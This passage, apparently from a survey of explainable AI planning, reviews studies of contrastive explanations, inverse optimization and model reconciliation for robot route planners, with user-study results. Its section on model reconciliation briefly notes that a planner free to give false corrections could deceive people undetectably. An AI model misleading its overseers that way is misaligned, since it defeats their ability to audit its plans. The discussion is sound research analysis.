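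The study used 16 price lists and 48 different questions. In half the questions, the robot had planned with the participant's prices, so its route was the best one. In the other half, it had planned with different weights, and a better route existed. The Waterloo study did not include bad recommendations of this kind.

All participants saw the robot's route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw the explanations, with one to three alternatives. As a check, participants had to calculate the total price of each proposed route and answer one easy question. Seven failed these checks, leaving 99, split almost evenly between the groups.

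The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with explanations as without them (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Sukkerd and colleagues describe this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds exaggerate the difference when most answers are right. Their statistical model implies roughly the following chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
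|---|---|---|
| The robot's route was the best | 68% | 89% |
| A better route existed | 44% | 75% |

People without explanations approved about 56% of the bad routes, not much less than the 68% of good routes they approved. Garlan warns that such people may trust the robot too much, since they tended to agree with it. People with explanations still approved about 25% of the bad routes, but this is a large improvement for an audit.

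Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points, a medium effect (d = 0.43). Participants were about as confident when the robot had the wrong weights as when it had the right ones (p = .89), so their confidence did not indicate whether the weights were right. Sukkerd and colleagues combined correctness and confidence into a score from −4 to +4, which rewards confidence in correct answers and penalises it in wrong ones. Explanations raised this score by 1.72 points (d = 0.62).

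Much of the gain probably came from the figures for the alternatives. Participants without an explanation had to find other routes on the map and estimate their collisions, while those with one could score each alternative and compare it with the robot's route. One better-scoring alternative was enough to prove that the robot's route wasn't the best. A third group given a plain table of the same alternatives would have shown whether the sentences themselves helped.

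### People who have no price list

Assigning preferences gave every question a correct answer, but it also removed a hard part of a real audit, which is working out what one's preferences are. Few people could say how many minutes a collision is worth, or how much worse it is to disturb a private office than a shared one. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, Chen, Boggess and colleagues regard uncertainty as inherent in people's preferences between objectives.

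The experiment shows that people who know what they want can check whether a plan provides it by comparing the plan with a few alternatives. Such explanations might also help people who are unsure, because choosing between 5 minutes with 0.2 collisions and 4 minutes with 0.4 is easier than stating how much a collision matters relative to time. But the template ends with the robot's judgment that the gain isn't worth the loss. People who already know how they weigh the two can check this judgment, but others may simply adopt it. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be stronger.

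*What Impact do my Preferences Have?* (Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson, 2024) presents a later tool that lets people set the weights themselves. Users compare the objectives in pairs with sliders, and the tool computes the weights from their answers. If safety matters twice as much as time, and time twice as much as privacy, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The tool displays the best route for those weights next to the best route for each single objective, with a table of costs and a short written explanation.

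Wohlrab and colleagues first gave seven people pen and paper and asked them which route would be best for given weights. Nobody could explain a chosen route satisfactorily unless only one objective counted. Seven people, four of them from the first group, later tried the tool on maps with 6 and 37 locations, and their explanations improved from task to task. All seven named the table of costs among their favourite features. This was a small pilot without a control group, and most participants worked in software or were studying it. The tasks used assigned weights, so the pilot didn't test whether people can use the tool to find out what they want.

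### What a few alternatives can miss

Showing one alternative per objective can give false reassurance. Suppose the building manager thinks a collision is only as bad as 5 minutes of travel. The direct route is then equivalent to 7 minutes of travel, the quiet route to 8.5 and the middle route to 9.5. The robot proposes the quiet route and offers the middle route as the faster alternative. The manager correctly judges that the quiet route is better than the middle one and approves the plan, although the direct route is best. Had the designer limited travel time to 6 minutes instead of 7.5, the program would have shown the direct route and the manager would have noticed that it was better.

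Sukkerd and colleagues don't report how often the alternatives in their experiment included a better route for the participant, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining errors had this cause. They suggest that a user's question could supply the limit. In *Interactive Explanation for Planning-Based Systems*, Zhao and Sukkerd (2019) began work on letting users ask why the robot didn't do something else.

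Weighted sums can't express every preference either. Someone who wants the safest route that arrives within 7 minutes wants the middle route, but no pair of weights would make the planner choose it. The middle route beats the direct route only if a collision counts as more than 30 minutes of travel, and it beats the quiet route only if a collision counts as less than 2.5 minutes.

As with reward bars, the designer has to choose the objectives by hand, along with the features of the building that affect each one, the words for them and the drawings of the routes. The search for alternatives won't reveal a concern the designer left out, because it looks only for improvements in the listed objectives.

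*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with a submarine that collects treasure. Its objectives are treasure and time, and plans with similar totals for both can send it to opposite sides of the map. If one side were another country's waters, the difference would matter, but the totals wouldn't show it. The paper's method flags pairs of plans with similar totals but different behavior. It can't determine whether a difference is important, so a person still has to inspect each pair.

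### Mapping the whole trade-off space

The weights can be misleading because their effect depends on how the designer scaled the objectives. *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two routes. The first is shorter and has fewer collisions, but it passes through a private and a semi-private location. The second avoids both locations. With equal weights on all three objectives, the planner takes the second route, even though it is worse on two of them. This happens because the planner scores each objective from 0 to 1 relative to the worst possible value. The second route gets a full 1 for intrusiveness, while the first gets only 0.15 for time and 0.5 for collisions.

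Wohlrab and colleagues ran the planner with many combinations of weights to show how the weights affect its plans. For a robot in a building with 69 locations, they collected 215 plans. A clustering program sorted these into four groups, so a user can consider four strategies instead of 215 plans. The researchers named the groups fast, balanced, collision-avoidant and intrusiveness-avoidant.

They also trained decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, to predict from the weights which action the planner would take at a particular point. In their second example, a fleet of drones tries to detect targets without being shot down. The tree for one decision early in the mission depends only on the weight given to survival. Below 0.82 the drones descend, from 0.82 to 0.91 they hold their altitude, and above that they climb. Raising the weight from 0.80 to 0.92 therefore changes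 this decision, even though the much larger increase from 0.1 to 0.8 does not.

Such a tree could help someone pass a prediction test, because it shows what the planner will do under weights they haven't tried. But Wohlrab and colleagues kept the map and the mission fixed when they collected the plans, so a new building would need new plans and a new tree. They didn't test the method on users, and they expect untrained people to find the plots hard to read. In *Focusing on What Matters*, Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues report using similar techniques to help decision makers in software architecture, manufacturing and robotics.

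## Answering "why this and not that?" about plans and policies

The navigation robot's planner chose which alternative routes to show, so people couldn't ask about other routes they had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) built a system in which the user names the alternative and the planner works out its consequences.

### What people ask about plans

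To find out what questions such a system would have to answer, they showed three short videos to 15 people with no background in planning. In the first, a family crossed a river by boat. In the second, trucks and planes delivered packages, and in the third, a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants wrote down 168 questions.

| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why did the plan include this action? | 75 |
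| Why this action rather than that one? | 35 |
| Why didn't the plan include this action? | 17 |
| Why at this time rather than another? | 14 |
| Why in this order? | 10 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues classed 90% of the questions as contrastive. For two of the videos, they had told participants to ask only about decisions in the plan, which encourages "why" questions. But they set no such restriction for the river crossing, and 65 of its 67 questions were "why" questions.

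The 90% figure also depends on reading "Why did it do this?" as "Why do this rather than not do it?" Only 35 questions included a particular action that should have replaced another. For many of the others, the explainer has to guess or ask what the person expected instead.

### Re-planning with the foil

The system answers a contrastive question in five steps:

1. The user asks why the plan does A rather than B.
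2. The program turns the foil, B, into a constraint.
3. It adds the constraint to the original planning problem.
4. The planner solves the new problem.
5. The program shows the two plans side by side, with their costs and with the differences highlighted.

For the delivery robot, the constraint could be "use corridor A", and the user would see a cost of 12.5 next to the original 11.5.

Krarup and colleagues use the example of a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. One pallet has to go to shelf 6, and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Only one robot can be at a shelf at a time. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can put a pallet on it, and a robot can't set up a shelf while carrying a pallet. In the original plan, Tom sets up both shelves and Jerry makes both deliveries, which takes 20.0 units of time.

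Tom passes shelf 6 early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load the pallet there. The program creates a new fact, "Tom has loaded this pallet", which becomes true only when Tom loads it, and adds this fact to the planner's goals. The new plan takes 23.5 units.

The user still has to work out why it is slower. Jerry reaches shelf 5 with the first pallet after 8 units, then waits there for 11 more while Tom sets up shelf 1, returns to shelf 6 for the second pallet and takes it away.

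Some questions get an unhelpful answer because the constraint only requires the action to happen, whether or not it serves a purpose. For example, if the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner has Tom set it up at the start and then continues much as before.

A user's suggestion can lead to a better plan than the original, because planners often stop before they find the best one. The new plan can also be better on one objective and worse on another, or the planner may find no plan that follows the suggestion. Krarup and colleagues don't assume that the planner's costs are correct, so users can keep a plan that the planner scores as worse. A user who does this may be considering something that the planner's objective leaves out.

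But comparing two plans can mislead, because the planner returns only one of the plans that satisfy the constraint. If that plan gives up something the user cares about, another might not. In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested answers that apply to every possible plan. Their program works out in advance which combinations of wishes no plan can satisfy. A parent who asks "Why can I not go shopping before sports?" learns that doing so would rule out taking a child to a music lesson.

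The test used three planning problems with 40 people each, and half of each group had access to these explanations. Each wish was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned a bonus for a high total. People with the explanations tended to find better combinations of wishes. This measures how well people solved the problem with the tool, which is more informative than a rating, although they didn't have to predict what the planner would do.

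Krarup and colleagues' own evaluation was weaker. Twenty volunteers explored the warehouse plan by asking questions. Half saw the new plans with highlighted differences and costs, and the other half saw the plans without them. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 with the highlighting and 3 without. Since both groups could ask contrastive questions, the comparison can't show whether asking them helped.

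### How people explain a worse plan

Comparing the warehouse plans shows that Tom's help adds 3.5 units of time, but the user has to work out why. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, studied the reasons people give for such differences. They showed 20 people the best plans for four problems, then added constraints that made the plans worse or the problem unsolvable. Each person explained eight of these changes, which gave 160 explanations.

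Suppose a planner delivers a package with truck 1, and someone asks why it didn't use truck 2. Answering that truck 2 has to take a longer route only describes the difference, while answering that it is too heavy for the bridge gives a cause, because without the weight limit both trucks would be equally fast. Removing a rule such as the weight limit from the problem is an abstraction. Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave causes and 37 only described differences, and 94% referred to something the researchers could remove as an abstraction.

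The same approach explains the warehouse plan. If two robots could be at the same shelf at once, Jerry wouldn't have to wait, and the plan would take about 20.5 units instead of 23.5. The rule against sharing a shelf therefore accounts for about 3 of the 3.5 extra units.

People's explanations were often incomplete or wrong. The researchers found 265 abstractions in them and checked each one by solving the problem without the rule in question. Only 159 (60%) removed the whole difference between the plans, while 58 removed part of it and 48 had no effect. In a problem about a satellite, several people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, but the satellite could do this while doing something else.

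Of the 159 abstractions that removed the whole difference, 127 also left the cost of the original plan unchanged. The researchers recommend that explanation programs look for abstractions with both properties. A program that only had to remove the difference could always do so by removing all the goals, which would make every plan equally good.

### A foil for a whole policy

The warehouse plan is a fixed list of actions. A policy covers every state, but a user's question usually mentions only a few of them. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to build a complete foil policy from such a question. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches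 a wall and then up.

The program adds a second set of values to the agent's learned Q-values:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ is the learned value, and $Q_I$ comes from a bonus for the actions in the question. The program sets this bonus high enough to make the agent prefer those actions. The foil policy chooses actions by $Q_f$, the sum of $Q_t$ and $Q_I$. The program multiplies the bonus by $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the current state and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the bonus fades. With $\sigma = 3$ steps, the factor is 0.37 at three steps and 0.02 at six, so the agent soon returns to its usual behaviour.

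The program then simulates both policies and translates the results into terms people understand, such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster". Its explanation lists the outcomes that occur under one policy but not the other. An RDX would list differences in expected reward instead.

The simplest version simulates only the most probable result of each action, which can hide the reason for a choice. With a collision penalty of 30 minutes, the delivery robot takes corridor B in the quiet building to avoid collisions. But the most probable trip down either corridor has no collision, so the comparison would show only that B takes 5 minutes longer. Van der Waa and colleagues also mention simulating the full range of possible outcomes, which would include the collisions.

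The researchers showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which one helped them understand the agent better. People tended to prefer explanations with more information, and explanations of the whole policy over explanations of a single action. The researchers point out that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so people may have found it trivial to have that action explained. The survey didn't test whether the preferred explanations improved anyone's understanding.

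### The smallest change that would make the foil best

A contrastive question also has an inverse answer, which gives the smallest change in the reward that would make the foil optimal. Suppose someone asks why the delivery robot avoids corridor A in the busy building. The corridors are equally good at a collision penalty of 12.5 minutes, so the answer is that the penalty is 15 minutes and the robot would take corridor A if the penalty were below 12.5.

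This makes part of an audit easier, because a building manager who can't say exactly how many minutes a collision is worth may still be sure it is worth more than 12.5. But that threshold applies only to the busy building. In the quiet one it is 25, so anyone who uses 12.5 as a general rule will predict the robot's route wrongly there.

The mathematics comes from inverse optimization, which means finding an objective or constraints that make given decisions optimal (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021, *Inverse Optimization*). Inverse reinforcement learning applies this idea to observed behaviour. Here the given decision is the foil, which the planner did not choose.

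Which change is smallest depends on how the designer measures size. Lowering the collision penalty from 15 to 12.5 makes the corridors equally good, and so does raising the penalty for each minute from 1 to 1.2. The second change is smaller in points (0.2 against 2.5), but the first is smaller as a percentage (17% against 20%).

Some foils have no such answer. In the building with four routes, no choice of weights makes the planner take the middle route. Telling the user this would still be useful, since it means adjusting the penalties won't help.

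*Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, 2021) applies inverse optimization to maps for robots and video games. The maps consist of polygons, each with a terrain type. In most of the examples, each metre of a path adds a penalty of 1 point on easy terrain and 8 points on hard terrain. A user draws a path and asks why it isn't the best one. The program then searches for the smallest number of polygons whose terrain type would have to change to make the user's path the best. These changes alter the penalty for crossing particular polygons, but not the penalty assigned to each terrain type.

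In the basic version of this problem, each connection $j$ on the map has a cost $w_j$, and the program can change any of these costs. It looks for new costs $w'_j$ that solve

$$\min_{w'} \sum_j |w'_j - w_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}_{w'}(\text{user's path}) \le \text{cost}_{w'}(\text{any other path})$$

A large map has far too many paths to compare, so Brandão and colleagues add them only as needed:

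1. Find the best path on the current map and add it to a list of rivals.
2. Find the fewest terrain changes to the original map that make the user's path at least as good as every rival on the list.
3. Find the best path on the changed map. If it is the user's path, stop. Otherwise, add it to the list and return to step 2.

They tested this on a model of a campus with several buildings. When the planner went round a building instead of climbing two staircases, the program found that 14 polygons on the stairs would have to become easy terrain for the planner to take the stairs. Finding this answer took half a second, while a general search through altered maps took 49 minutes. Another question had 22 different answers of equal size. Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) extended the approach to road networks, where the changes can involve closures, one-way streets, speed limits and congestion.

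Brandão and colleagues also ran a prediction test with 19 people who had used or developed planners for more than a year. Participants saw two paths on a map and guessed which was faster, without knowing the speed on each type of terrain. After each of six questions about the same map, they saw the right answer and an explanation. Median accuracy was 80% for people shown one minimal set of terrain changes and 65% for those shown only the paths' travel times.

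People who saw every minimal set (up to 27 of them) also had a median of about 65%. Brandão and colleagues suggest that so many answers overwhelmed them. But each map had six questions, so a gap of 15 percentage points is about one question, and only 12 or 13 people saw each kind of explanation. People also made their first guess on each map before seeing any explanation of it.

### Do contrastive explanations help?

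Two further studies seem to disagree about whether contrastive explanations help. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, reported that such explanations increase understanding. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, found that they had no clear advantage over complete explanations and had several disadvantages.

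Chen and colleagues showed 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk three maps, each with a robot's route and seven levels of explanation, from none to detailed. One of the simplest was "We move east at grid 10." Others added a reason, either that the move led to the shortest route or that it left the most flexibility in choosing later routes. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it.

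Adding either reason raised the ratings for understanding. Some explanations covered only critical states, which Chen and colleagues chose by the gap in value between the best and worst moves, as HIGHLIGHTS does. Leaving out the other states lowered the ratings, even though the choice of move in those states did not affect the route's length. When people compared descriptions of the whole route, 58% preferred the full list of moves and 26% preferred the list of critical moves.

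According to the abstract, contrastive explanations improved understanding. The version that combined the reasons with critical states did not improve understanding as Chen and colleagues had expected, but people read that version faster than the full list. The ratings also measure whether people felt they understood a sentence, which is easier than understanding the robot.

Narayanan and colleagues showed participants a position in a maze and asked them to predict the agent's next move using a decision tree. A complete tree always led to a move, while a contrastive tree sometimes led to "same as Alice". Alice was a simple policy that participants had memorised: go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if blocked. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones had nine or ten.

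Of the 87 people recruited, 36 failed the practice questions twice and were left out. The remaining 51 answered questions with both kinds of tree:

| Size of complete tree | Size of contrastive tree | Accuracy with complete tree | Accuracy with contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No clear difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
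| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete | No clear difference |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Contrastive trees were not significantly better on any measure, even when they were about half the size. Remembering Alice's policy may have taken extra effort, although 98% of participants could recall it when asked.

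The two studies used "contrastive" to mean different things. Chen and colleagues added a reason to a short sentence, so their contrastive version contained more information than the plain one. Narayanan and colleagues gave people the same policy in two formats, and the contrastive format required an extra step. Both results fit a simpler pattern, in which people do better, or feel that they do, when an explanation leaves no gaps for them to fill.

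Length probably matters too. Even the large trees fitted on a screen. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to compare more favourably when a complete explanation would be too big to follow, but they didn't test this.

Their participants could also see the tree while making each prediction, unlike the people who learned about an agent from reward bars and then had to predict its move on a new map. The policies came from randomly generated rules, not from maximising a reward. Someone could predict every move from such a tree without learning anything about an objective, so doing well on this test would not prepare anyone for an audit.

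### Explaining a pattern of behaviour

Some problems only become visible across many choices. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music recommender that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of all requests. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, so asking "why this song rather than that one?" won't reveal the problem. They propose letting people ask about the pattern itself.

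The user defines a behaviour measure, $m(\pi)$, which is higher the more strongly a policy $\pi$ shows the behaviour. For tailgating, the measure could be the average probability that a car does not slow down when it is close behind another. A contrastive version subtracts the probability of the foil from that of the chosen action. The delivery robot with noisy choices takes corridor B on 73% of its trips through the busy building and A on the other 27%, so this measure is 0.46, and the question "why B rather than A?" becomes a question about why the measure is high.

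Rachum and colleagues demonstrate a measure on a simulated car. The car loses 1 point for a collision and gains up to 0.4 points per step for speed, plus up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. Early in training, the car learned to avoid crashes by driving slowly in the right-hand lane. Later it sped up and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. Two and a half steps at top speed offset the penalty for one crash, not counting any later rewards the car loses by crashing.

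To track this behaviour, the researchers picked six situations in which an action had led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the policy's probabilities of taking those actions. Once they had seen the pattern, they could explain the crashes from the reward function alone.

They describe how three existing methods could explain a behaviour measure in harder cases. The first would look for the training experiences that raised the measure, the second for the inputs that contribute most to it, and the third for the smallest change to the policy that would lower it to a chosen level. They haven't implemented any of these or tested them on users.

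Another difficulty is choosing the situations in which to measure a policy. If overtaking is measured with cars 20 metres ahead, a policy that pulls out at 10 metres could score low even if it overtakes just as often as one that pulls out at 20. An auditor who relied on that score would conclude that the car rarely overtakes.

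## Correcting the human's model of the planner

Someone who asks why the delivery robot took corridor B may be wrong about the building. If they think corridor A is empty, comparing the planner's costs for A and B won't help much, because the cost for A will look like a mistake. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed explaining a plan by correcting such errors. The program it describes compares the robot's model of the task with the person's and looks for a small set of true corrections that would make the robot's plan the best one in the person's model too.

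### Goals and costs in place of a reward

The method comes from classical planning, in which every action has one outcome. A classical planning model lists the facts that hold at the start, the facts that must hold at the end (the goal) and the available actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The cost of a plan $\pi$ in a model $M$, written $C(\pi, M)$, is the sum of its actions' costs if the plan reaches the goal and infinite otherwise. A plan with the lowest cost is optimal, and that cost is written $C^*_M$.

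Goals and costs together play the part of the reward function, and failing to reach the goal is infinitely bad.

Model reconciliation uses two such models, the model the robot plans with, $M^R$, and the person's belief about that model, $M^H$. The program breaks both into single statements, such as "the block starts at location 1", "the block must end at location 2" or "moving costs 1". A correction to $M^H$ either adds a statement from $M^R$ or removes one that $M^R$ doesn't contain. The program therefore treats errors about goals or costs the same way as errors about the world.

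Let $\pi^*$ be the robot's plan and $\widehat{M}$ the person's model after the corrections. The explanation is complete if

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

In the corrected model, no other plan is cheaper than the robot's.

### How many corrections are enough?

Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to carry a block to another location. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. Tucking the arm also lowers the robot's torso, and the robot may topple if it moves in any other position.

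A person who doesn't know this thinks the robot can simply pick up the block, move and put it down, so tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. Their model lacks three statements:

- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

Telling the person that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the robot's plan look optimal to them. This is a minimally complete explanation, the smallest set of corrections that has this effect. It can stop working if the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, because they will then expect the robot to lower it as a separate step, and the original plan will look impossible.

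A monotonic explanation avoids this problem, because the plan stays optimal no matter which other true corrections the person receives later. The smallest monotonic explanation for Fetch consists of the two statements about the torso.

| Explanation | What it includes | Corrections for Fetch | Always makes the plan optimal | Always survives later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | 3 | Yes | Yes |
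| Plan patch | Differences in the actions that the plan uses | 3 | No | No |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | 1 | Yes | No |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that keep it optimal | 2 | Yes | Yes |

After a monotonic explanation, further corrections to the person's model won't change their view of this plan, but the explanation can still leave them with a wrong model of the robot. Someone who has heard only the two statements about the torso will think that Fetch could lower its torso and move with its arm stretched out. That plan also has four actions, so in a prediction test they would have no reason to choose the correct plan over it. If they were driving the robot, they could tip it over.

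### Searching through models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets. Each time, it solves the planning problem in the corrected model and checks whether the robot's plan is optimal there. The first set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal is the smallest.

To find a monotonic explanation, the program starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of differences it can leave out while the robot's plan stays optimal, even if the person later learns some of them. The explanation consists of the remaining differences. If leaving out a particular set makes the plan suboptimal, the program can skip every larger set that contains it.

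Both searches can be slow, since ten differences between the models give 1,024 possible sets of corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues tested their program on standard planning problems, creating the "human" models by randomly deleting parts of the robot's. On block-stacking problems, finding a minimally complete explanation took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

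The explanations were sometimes much shorter than the full list of differences. With ten differences, two or three corrections were enough for the blocks problems, and one or two for the planetary rover problems. But in a set of delivery problems with five differences, the program needed four or all five.

### One missing fact about a corridor

Suppose a person knows the delivery robot's reward function exactly but thinks corridor A is empty. They expect the robot to take A, at a cost of 5 against 11.5 for B. A single correction, that corridor A has 0.5 expected collisions, raises its cost to 12.5 and makes B optimal. (Classical planning has no chance events such as collisions, but Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, note that researchers have extended model reconciliation to MDPs.)

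The human was missing a fact about the world, and no statement about the reward could have replaced it. If corridor A were empty, it would be faster and safer than B, so it would be the better choice at any collision penalty.

Suppose a building manager knows how crowded both corridors are but thinks the collision penalty is 1,000. B is already optimal in the manager's model, so the minimally complete explanation is empty. The minimally monotonic explanation is also empty, because B remains optimal at the true penalty of 15. The manager will approve the trip without learning the real penalty and will wrongly expect the robot to take B in the quiet building. Of the explanations in the table, only a model patch is sure to reveal the error. An auditor who receives only the corrections needed to justify a plan can therefore remain badly wrong about the reward.

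The corrections also have to be true. Falsely telling the person who thinks A is empty that corridor B takes only 3 minutes would also make B optimal in their model, at a cost of 4.5 against 5 for A. The person couldn't detect the falsehood by checking the arithmetic. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a planner without this restriction could deceive people.

### A robot that looks for errors about the reward

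*Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) studies people who are wrong about the reward itself. Its framework, RARE, lets a robot infer from a person's actions which part of the reward they have missed. In the paper's example, the top left cell of a grid is worth 10 points and the top right cell is worth 100. Someone who could reach either but heads for the left one probably doesn't know about the 100 points.

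The method has four steps:

1. Split the reward into components, and train a policy for each combination of components that the person might know about.
2. Compare the person's actions with these policies to estimate which reward they have in mind.
3. Simulate what will happen if they carry on, and what would happen if they knew about one more component.
4. Tell them about the component that would improve the outcome most, if this is worth an interruption.

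For the second step, Tabrez and colleagues give each candidate reward $R_i$ a weight based on how probable it makes the person's actions, $T$:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(P(T \mid R_i))}{\sum_j \exp(P(T \mid R_j))}$$

This formula can give two rewards nearly equal weight even when the actions are much more likely under one of them. If the actions have a probability of 0.01 under one reward and 0.0001 under another, the formula gives the first reward a weight of 50.2%, while Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities would give it 99%.

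RARE assumes that people plan well but have an incomplete reward in mind. Suppose it observes someone taking corridor A in the busy building. If they don't know about the collision penalty, A seems to cost 5 and B 10, and telling them about the penalty will change their choice. But if they already know about it and think A is empty, telling them again won't help. RARE would attribute the choice to an incomplete reward in both cases.

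Tabrez and colleagues tested the framework with 26 people, each of whom worked with a robot arm to fill a six-by-six grid with coloured blocks. No row could repeat a colour, and blocks of the same colour could not touch, even diagonally. The person filled the three rows on their side while the robot filled the others. After choosing a block, the person had to solve a multiplication problem before placing it, which gave the robot time to object.

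In one condition, the robot warned people when a move would make the puzzle impossible to finish. In the other, it also told them which rule they would end up breaking. Ten people received warnings alone and ten received warnings with reasons. The other six made no mistakes, so the robot never interrupted them.

Eight of the ten people who received only warnings reached an impossible position that ended the game early, compared with two of the ten who also received reasons. If reasons made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time. The researchers hadn't expected it, because the robot warned both groups about fatal moves, but many people ignored the warnings that came without reasons. One wrote, "I did not believe it as it did not give details".

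People who received reasons also rated the robot as more helpful than did those who received only warnings (p < .009). The two groups' ratings of its intelligence did not differ significantly (p = .225).

The experiment doesn't clearly show that the robot corrected anyone's idea of the reward. The researchers had taught everyone the rules and used practice puzzles to check that they understood them. But people couldn't foresee when a legal move would make the puzzle unsolvable several moves later. The reasons may have helped them look ahead, or simply made the warnings more believable. All the warnings were correct, so the experiment didn't test whether people would reject a bad one that came with a plausible reason.

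Another limit of RARE is that it needs a separate policy for each possible reward, so ten reward components would require training 1,024 policies. Tabrez and colleagues also point out that their version looks only for components that people have missed, not for ones they wrongly believe exist.

### Search and rescue with an outdated map

In a second paper with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation on people. In their scenario, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander follows its progress from outside. The commander's map predates the disaster, so it doesn't show which routes the rubble has blocked or opened.

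To see how people explain plans, the first part of the study had participants take the robot's role and explain 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve people had to convince the commander that each route would work and was the best available. They mostly marked every difference between the maps. Ten others also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

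This suggests that people can find minimal explanations when they have a reason to, but don't necessarily prefer them. The maps differed in only a few places and nobody had a time limit, so marking everything was easy.

The task also steered people towards corrections, because they had to annotate a map. Even so, they were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes. Some compared the cost of the robot's route with the costs of other routes. Knowing which corridors are open doesn't tell the commander which route is shortest, so comparing costs can save the commander some work.

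In the second part, 27 people took the commander's role. For each of 12 maps, they saw a route and had to decide whether it was the best or just workable. They could first ask for an explanation, which showed some or all of the changes to their map. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5.

People who asked for an explanation usually answered correctly. But after a model patch or a minimally complete explanation, the correct answer was always that the route was the best one, so someone who trusted every route with such an explanation would have been right every time. The results for plan patches are better evidence of understanding, because on some maps a plan patch showed only that the route was workable, and people generally recognised this.

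A robot can also avoid having to explain its route by taking the one the person expects. In this study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that were optimal on the commander's old map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. Routes that balanced the two aims had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

People asked for explanations less often when the route was optimal on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 7 percentage points, so a little doubt was enough to justify it. Chakraborti and colleagues take these requests as a sign that people aren't perfect planners, because perfect planners would already have known that no other route on their map was better.

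### When the program doesn't have the person's model

The search for corrections needs the person's model as an input. In the search-and-rescue study, the researchers supplied it by giving participants the outdated map. Outside an experiment, few people could write down everything they believe about a robot.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) infers the relevant part of the human's model from the person's question. The robot is a wheelchair with an arm, for people with severe motor impairments. If someone asks why it can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model matches the phrase to the names in the robot's software. The program then checks whether the robot has data on that kind of object, whether the action is already possible, whether the robot has located the object in the room, and whether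 some precondition is unmet. The explanation is based on the first check that accounts for the problem.

The person can then correct the robot. Suppose the robot won't put a mug in the microwave because its model lists the door as closed. The person can reply that the door is open, and the program changes the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 method only ever changes the person's model, so it would have replaced the person's correct belief about the door with the robot's mistaken one.

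Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 situations, three times each. It correctly explained problems with missing objects every time, and problems with unmet preconditions 79% of the time. Some of the errors came from obscure names, such as a kitchen cabinet that the software listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a dictionary of these names raised accuracy on unmet preconditions to 92%. These figures measure whether the explanations matched the robot's state, and the researchers have yet to run a user study. The system also can't yet resolve disagreements about goals, which are part of what replaces the reward in classical planning.

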